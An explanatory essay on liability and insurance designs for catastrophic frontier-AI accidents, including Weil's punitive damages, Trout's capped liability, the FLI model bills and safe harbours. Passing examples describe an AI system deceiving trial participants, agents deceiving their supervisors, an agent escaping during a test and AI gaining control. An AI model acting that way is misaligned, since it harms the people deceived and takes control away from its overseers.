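The worst accidents that people fear from frontier AI would cost far more than the liability caps in the nuclear and oil spill laws, and some would leave no one alive to collect damages. Since 2024, several writers and campaigners have designed liability rules for such accidents. The law professor Gabriel Weil would charge developers for the catastrophic risks that smaller accidents reveal. Cristian Trout would adapt the nuclear liability model. The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. There are no public reports of a legislature adopting any of these designs.

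### Why ordinary liability deters catastrophes poorly

Liability makes a company careful because the company expects to pay for the harm it causes. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so an accident that killed a million people would cost about $10 trillion. Weil said in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, enough for roughly 1,000 deaths. Once the first few thousand deaths have bankrupted a company, it loses nothing more from the remaining deaths. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof".

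No one could sue after human extinction, and probably no one could after a disaster that shut down the courts. The developer's executives would be risking their own lives too, but they would bear only a tiny part of the total loss.

Ramakrishnan gives an example with a developer that has $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose between three safety programmes or do nothing. Under strict liability, it risks losing its $5 billion, while society risks the full $200 billion:

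| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected total cost | Society's expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but the basic one is cheapest for the developer.

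Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives better incentives here, because a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care, the developer's total cost falls to $50 million, less than the $60 million it expects to lose with the basic one. But if the court would require the comprehensive programme, the developer still does better by choosing the basic one and risking bankruptcy. When a company is small compared with the damage it could do, negligence therefore improves its incentives only if the required care costs less than the company expects to lose by taking less care.

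### What American tort law already requires

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 primer by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey for the American research institute RAND, describes what developers could owe under existing law. According to its key findings, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024), AI developers have a duty of reasonable care by default, and a developer may greatly increase the damages it could owe if it skips the industry's best safety practices, such as rigorous testing and safeguards against misuse.

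A company owes the duty to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, not just its customers, as Ramakrishnan, Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung explained on Lawfare. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI development, even voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence cases.

The RAND primer also found substantial uncertainty, since states may disagree about when a developer must pay for what a criminal did with its model. Suppose terrorists use a model to make a pathogen and release it in three states. The victims could all sue for negligence, but a court in one state might hold the developer responsible while a court in another blames only the terrorists.

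Courts are unlikely to apply strict liability to frontier models without a statute. They have generally refused to treat selling dangerous things, such as guns, as an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger comes from how the buyer uses them. The latest Restatement of tort law, an influential summary of the rules American courts follow, also excludes activities in common use from that category. Ramakrishnan expects this exclusion to become a bigger obstacle as more companies build models with dangerous capabilities.

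Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about whether negligence law covers a careful developer whose model fails in a way nobody could prevent. Weil thinks it does not, because a court could not name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model despite a substantial risk can itself be careless. Judges sometimes dismiss such claims when ordinary social norms permit the risk, as when a driver takes a longer route for the scenery, but Ramakrishnan sees no such norm for releasing a potentially dangerous AI system. No court has settled the question, so a legislature that wanted these developers to be liable would have to write that into law.

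### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes strict liability, compulsory insurance with required coverage that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and a new kind of punitive damages. Courts would award these damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an accident small enough to compensate shows that the developer had also risked a catastrophe.

The formula comes from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

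S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensation.
- CT is all the compensable harm to be expected from the developer's conduct.
- EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average of that measure across all compensable injuries.

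Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident that does $10 million of damage to a hospital. N, the expected harm from the catastrophe, is $1 billion. CT, the expected harm from the smaller accident, is $100,000. If that accident happens, CP, the hospital's actual loss, is $10 million, or 100 times CT. If EP and EA are equal, the hospital gets punitive damages of 100 times N, or $100 billion.

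The award has to be that large because the developer pays it only if the smaller accident happens. A 1 in 100 chance of paying $100 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophic risk it created. The award would fall to $10 billion if the accident had a 1 in 10 chance and $2 billion if it had an even chance, and rise to $1 trillion at 1 in 1,000. Few developers could pay $100 billion, and Weil estimates that insurers cover a tenth of that. The judgment-proof problem therefore returns whenever warning accidents are rare.

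Weil doesn't apply the formula consistently. He defines CT as expected harm, but suggests estimating it by adding up the harm the system has actually done. With that estimate, the hospital's share is all of N, so it receives $1 billion. The developer then expects to pay only $10 million for a risk worth $1 billion.

His main example has the same problem. In Weil (2024), *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so each participant gets $20 million in punitive damages. Those damages charge the developer for the full risk only if an accident like this was certain to happen.

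The last part of the formula, EP, is meant to stop developers from fixing only the accidents that lead to lawsuits. Suppose half the expected compensable harm comes from agents that deceive their supervisors and half from agents that make arithmetic mistakes. If halving the harm from deception would also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP for deception is 1. If halving the harm from arithmetic mistakes would cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP for those mistakes is 0.2. A victim of deception would then get five times as much in punitive damages as a victim of bad arithmetic with the same injury.

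The hardest number to estimate is N. Weil would have experts list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then use tests to estimate whether the model is capable of each and how likely it would be to do it. The jury would then decide what probability a reasonable person with the developer's information should have assigned at the time of training or release. Experts could use the accident to choose which dangers to examine, but the jury could not use hindsight to raise the probability.

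Weil accepts that juries would sometimes misjudge the risk. He thinks it is enough if their awards roughly follow the risk and are not biased in one direction, because what matters is what developers expect to pay. He also argues that regulators deciding how strict to be must estimate the same risk earlier and with less information.

### Constitutional limits on punitive damages

American courts currently award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so a merely careless developer would not owe them. State courts or legislatures could change that rule, but the US Constitution's guarantee of due process would still limit how large the awards can be.

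In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court rejected $2 million in punitive damages for a man who lost $4,000 because he was sold a repainted car as new. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards far above a single-digit ratio of punitive damages to compensation would be constitutional. In Weil's example, the trial participants would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation, and the hospital would receive 10,000 times its compensation. If punitive damages were limited to nine times compensation, each participant would get at most $900,000, and the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages for a risk valued at $2 billion.

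Charging developers for harm to other people is also legally vulnerable. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people who are not part of the lawsuit. Weil's awards would be based mostly on harm to people who could have been injured but were not. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) gives him some support. The Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused much larger losses. But that scheme was deliberate fraud, and the decision came before the Court's stricter rulings on punitive damages.

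Weil admits that these barriers are formidable and that nobody has based punitive damages on a disaster that didn't happen. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, adds that developers might respond to such unpredictable awards by hiring better lawyers instead of building safer models. A legislature would probably be on safer constitutional ground if it charged developers an advance fee for risk, because the fee does not depend on the size of one victim's injury.

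### Trout's capped liability and government cover

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system of this kind, modelled on the nuclear industry's. It would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. The law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of weapon or technical failure involved, or whether they affected critical infrastructure.

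For these events the developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else could be sued. If a power company's AI agent shut down the electricity grid, the victims could claim only from the developer, even if the power company had deployed the agent badly. Victims would not have to work out who was responsible, and insurers would not have to set money aside for the same accident under several companies' policies. The drawback is that the power company would have less reason to be careful.

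The developer's liability would have a cap, and the developer would have to carry insurance up to that amount. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a developer pays, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would make it pay more than it does now. He doubts that raising the cap much above about $200 billion would lead to better precautions, and thinks developers would instead build and release less.

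Because insurers can't price a rare catastrophe from past claims, he expects them to study how models fail and inspect the companies they cover. American nuclear insurers employ engineers to inspect plants. After one utility ignored its warnings, the industry's own safety institute took them to the company's board and the nuclear regulator, which got the chief executive and chief operating officer fired.

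Some harms are too large for any insurer to cover, so Trout's other paper proposes that the government cover them and charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on its estimated risk. For a run with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, a fee equal to the expected harm would be $1 billion, which the developer would pay before training.

The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers' own, using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which pays people more for answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If experts guess that 20 percent of their colleagues will put a risk at 1 in 1,000 and 30 percent do, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. Under certain conditions, the best strategy is to answer honestly. Developers would still want to understate the risk because they pay the fee, so Trout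 would exclude each developer's answers when setting that developer's fee and make sure that most respondents were independent.

This method can reward experts for honesty, but it can't ensure that they are right about an event that has never happened. Trout acknowledges that it needs more testing. The government couldn't compensate anyone after human extinction, so for that risk the fee would be a tax on risk rather than insurance. Trout would spend the money on safety research and give the largest public top-ups to projects that many developers contribute to.

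Weil (2024) rejects the nuclear model of capped liability for AI. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, so regulators can write rules that control the risk the cap leaves to the public. Nobody knows how to do this for arbitrarily capable AI systems, so he wants developers or their insurers to bear all of the risk. His objection would not apply if the government also charged developers an accurate fee for the risk above the cap, because they would then pay for that part too.

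Another proposal is modeled on the way reactor owners insure one another. Under Benjamin Gil Friedman's "shared residual liability", if a developer failed and could not pay all the damages it owed, its rivals would pay part of the rest. Each firm would then benefit from making the others safer, for example by sharing methods for keeping models under control (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). The rivals would probably object that they had no say in how the failed company was run.

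### The Future of Life Institute's model bills

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would have a state declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable for "catastrophic harm", which means at least one of the following:

- the deaths of 100 or more people
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people
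- more than $1 billion in property damage
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Deaths, injuries and damage count toward the bill's threshold for catastrophic harm if they come from a single event or add up over 12 months. A developer whose chatbots contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year could therefore be strictly liable. But the family of the twentieth victim would not know whether strict liability applied until the other deaths came to light. The bill also lets "any person suffering catastrophic harm" sue. Courts would have to interpret this as anyone hurt in a qualifying catastrophe, because one person's harm cannot meet a threshold of 100 deaths.

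Under the bill, victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that proving either is impossible when a few laboratories control the evidence. Victims would still have to prove that the model caused the harm, and the bill gives them no presumption of causation or special access to the developer's records.

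If several frontier developers contributed to a model, a victim could collect the full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Businesses that deploy the model, cloud companies, universities and ordinary users could not be sued under the act, though other laws would still apply to them. Any contract that made them cover a developer's liability under the act would be void.

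A developer that published a model's weights would be strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or modified version within five years of release. For example, a group might remove the model's safeguards and use it to design a weapon two years after release. The developer would have to pay for a resulting catastrophe if a court found this kind of misuse foreseeable, even though it no longer controlled the model.

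Unlike the AI LEAD Act in the US Senate, the ARCH Act covers development and training as well as release, so it could apply to an agent that escaped during a test. The known damage from the Hugging Face break-in is probably too small to qualify, unless a court counted the company as critical infrastructure.

The ARCH Act neither caps damages nor requires insurance. At $10 million per death, a disaster that killed 100 people would cost about $1 billion, which the largest developers could pay. The act would therefore work reasonably well for disasters near its threshold. It would do much less about disasters large enough to bankrupt the developer, because it makes lawsuits easier to win without ensuring there is money to pay the damages.

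The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) proposes a milder bill. It would make frontier models products under a state's existing product liability law and treat the developer as the manufacturer, unless someone else had made substantial, unforeseeable changes to the model. Courts would judge whether a model was defective from factors such as its testing, its safety protocols and whether people could control it. The bill has no catastrophe threshold, so the family of a single harmed child could sue under it. Distributors and deployers would share liability with the developer.

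### A shield in return for safety steps

The opposite approach, a safe harbour, protects a developer from lawsuits if it takes specified precautions. Illinois's failed SB 3444 would have done this for developers that published safety documents. In 2025 the writer Dean Ball proposed a more demanding version, in which private bodies would certify developers, as in California's SB 813. Certification would protect a developer from suits over its customers' misuse of its models. RAND's *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of a panel discussion, lists safe harbours among six tools for managing AI risks.

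Ramakrishnan's point about bankruptcy supports a liability shield as well as negligence. A developer that would go bankrupt in any large disaster still has a reason to take a precaution if doing so removes its liability. In his example, a shield that required the advanced safety programme would persuade the developer to spend $50 million. With a shield, legislators or certifiers would choose the precautions beforehand, whereas in a negligence case the court decides after the accident what the developer should have done.

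Haykel argued against SB 813 that the science is too immature to justify shielding developers from liability in advance, and this objection applies to all such shields. Once a developer qualifies, it also has little legal reason to look for better precautions. SB 3444 set an even weaker condition because it mainly required developers to publish documents, and a company can publish an accurate document about a dangerous model.

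Liability shields can be fairer to victims when they come with another way to get compensation. Since the 1980s, US law has largely protected vaccine makers from injury suits, but injured people can claim from a no-fault fund. Ramakrishnan cites research crediting this protection with reviving the vaccine industry. SB 3444 did not include a compensation fund.

### How the designs answer the objections to earlier bills

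Opponents of earlier proposals argued that they duplicated existing law, made the industry less competitive or addressed harms that nobody had shown. These designs answer the objections in different ways:

| Design | Overlap with existing law | Competitiveness | Evidence | Likely industry reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weil | Adds to negligence law and changes the rules on punitive damages | Costs rise with the risk and are hard to predict | Juries estimate the risk after an accident | Opposition, because developers get nothing in return |
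| Trout | Replaces other claims over critical events | A cap and premiums make costs predictable | Insurers and surveyed experts estimate the risk | Less opposition, because of the cap |
| ARCH Act | Adds a claim for very large disasters | Uncapped, but affects few companies | Victims need not prove fault or a defect | Opposition from developers, especially of open models |
| Product bill | Settles an open question in existing law | Treats developers like other manufacturers | Gives courts factors for judging a defect | Opposition from developers and perhaps deployers |
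| Shield | Removes claims that victims have now | Lowers developers' costs | Relies on precautions of unproven value | Support from some developers |

Overlap with existing law should be a smaller problem than it was for the EU's AI Liability Directive, because the designs that increase liability all do more than make fault easier to prove. The product bill is the most exposed to this objection, since much of it will be unnecessary if courts decide on their own that chatbots are products.

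Weil's formula could hurt competitiveness because it would produce the kind of very large, unpredictable claims that led DuPont to stop supplying implant makers. Ball, in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, worries that tort liability could halt software innovation in general, and notes that no law now protects software developers from such liability. Trout's cap addresses this worry best, though the compulsory insurance would be expensive for a new company trying to train its first large model.

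The lack of evidence matters less for a rule that applies only after a disaster, such as the ARCH Act, than for one that charges developers in advance. Trout's fee would require developers to pay for catastrophes that sceptics don't believe will happen. Weil's damages fall in between, because they require an actual accident but depend mostly on a hypothetical one.

The ARCH Act's exemptions might weaken the coalition that opposed SB 1047 by protecting most startups from being sued. They would not remove the main fear of investors such as Andreessen Horowitz, that large developers would stop releasing open models, and the five-year rule would make that outcome more likely. Trout's design could attract support from insurers, who would gain customers, and from companies that use AI, which would gain immunity. It resembles the bargain that helped the nuclear law pass, but AI companies have kept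 building without such a bargain.

### What insurers cover in 2026

Weil's and Trout's designs both depend on insurance, but little insurance is available for catastrophic AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most cover for AI agents is "silent", meaning that it comes from ordinary cyber or liability policies that don't mention AI. Insurers may therefore have to pay for an agent's mistakes without having charged for the risk. The report's contributors include people at insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic.

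Insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A business with such an exclusion in its policy would have to pay for its chatbot's mistakes itself, unless it bought separate cover.

Insurers have good reason to be cautious. They usually rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but three providers supply the models for more than 80 percent of business deployments, so one flaw could lead to thousands of claims at once. Past claims are also a poor guide to future ones because the tasks that AI agents can complete keep getting longer. Yet nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses reported a mature system for governing autonomous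 agents.

Trout and colleagues think insurance policies that explicitly cover AI agents could have limits in the billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Those limits would cover many accidents near the ARCH Act's threshold, but they are far below Trout's suggested $200 billion and the $1 trillion that Weil's paper used as the limit of insurability. For the largest risks, such as biological weapons or a loss of control, Trout and colleagues suggest a mutual insurer owned by the developers, special liability laws, government support and catastrophe bonds.

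Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, also favour catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money in advance and earn high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the money pays for the damage and the investors lose it. This brings in much more capital than insurers have, and a developer can see from the interest rate how dangerous investors think it is. Investors would need to agree beforehand on what counts as an AI disaster, which is harder than agreeing on the strength of a hurricane.

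A law that required $100 billion of insurance today would therefore be close to a ban on frontier models, unless a developer could persuade its investors to set aside that much money. Weil accepts this because he thinks a company shouldn't deploy a model if it can't convince an insurer or its own investors that the model is safe enough. In the interview, he suggested starting with a low limit for what counts as insurable. If a developer then showed that it could buy a $100 billion policy, only larger risks would count toward its punitive damages.

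Trout prefers a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophes and only a few large developers. He would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would have no independent reason to check their safety. Critics doubt that outside insurers would check safety well either. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff argue from the experience of cyber insurance that liability and insurance are limited tools for AI safety. Insurers in other markets have sometimes undercharged to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout replies that a single specialised insurer with a few compulsory customers would not have to compete for them. Because such an insurer could charge too much, he would prefer a mutual insurer.

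### Whether liability would make developers safer

Weil's proposal in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* depends on small accidents coming before large ones. The paper drew the objection that a system might cause a catastrophe without warning, or gain control before a court could decide a complicated case. Weil agreed that his approach would work poorly if developers expected few warnings, and offered compulsory insurance as a partial answer, since an insurer might worry about a risk that the developer dismissed.

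The break-ins of 2026 suggest that at least some dangerous behaviour first appears in accidents that courts could compensate. But courts can award punitive damages only if somebody sues, and Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, decided not to. A developer facing a $1 billion punitive award would also have a strong reason to settle quietly, so the public might never learn what the accident had revealed about the risk.

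Ramakrishnan's most troubling objection is that liability may discourage developers from looking for dangers. An internal test that reveals a serious risk can become evidence against the company, and society relies on these companies to find and disclose such risks. He argues that no change to the liability rules would fully solve this, so he wants government or independent experts to make sure developers investigate.

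Strict liability slightly reduces a developer's incentive to avoid testing, because victims don't need internal documents to prove that the company was careless. The damages Weil proposes partly restore that incentive, because they depend on what the developer knew or should have known. The "should have known" standard is meant to stop companies from benefiting when they avoid tests, but it is easier to prove what a company knew from a test report than what it should have known from a test it never ran.

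Weil would use subsidies to address Ramakrishnan's worry about lost benefits, while still charging developers for all the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy doesn't change the decision about a particular feature. If a developer must pay whenever somebody misuses its model's ability to find security flaws, it has a reason to block that ability even for the defenders who need it. Only a subsidy for that specific ability would help, and he doubts that a legislature could design thousands of such subsidies.

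Like the Trump administration, Weil prefers liability to regulation because liability gives companies a reason to find new precautions. He still supports some rules, if the statute says they do not displace tort claims. He also concedes that courts can't handle every danger. Writing for the Institute for Law & AI, he gives the example of a laboratory whose published model helps competitors catch up, which leads the top companies to rush, and one of them causes a disaster. Holding the first laboratory liable would not be feasible. Liability would also do little about a foreign government that steals a model, or about a developer in a country whose courts won't enforce an American judgment.

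Little direct evidence exists about how much difference any of these rules would make. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 American experts because the effectiveness of legal measures against AI catastrophes was still uncertain. Studies of liability in other industries mostly concern companies that could afford to pay for the harm they caused.
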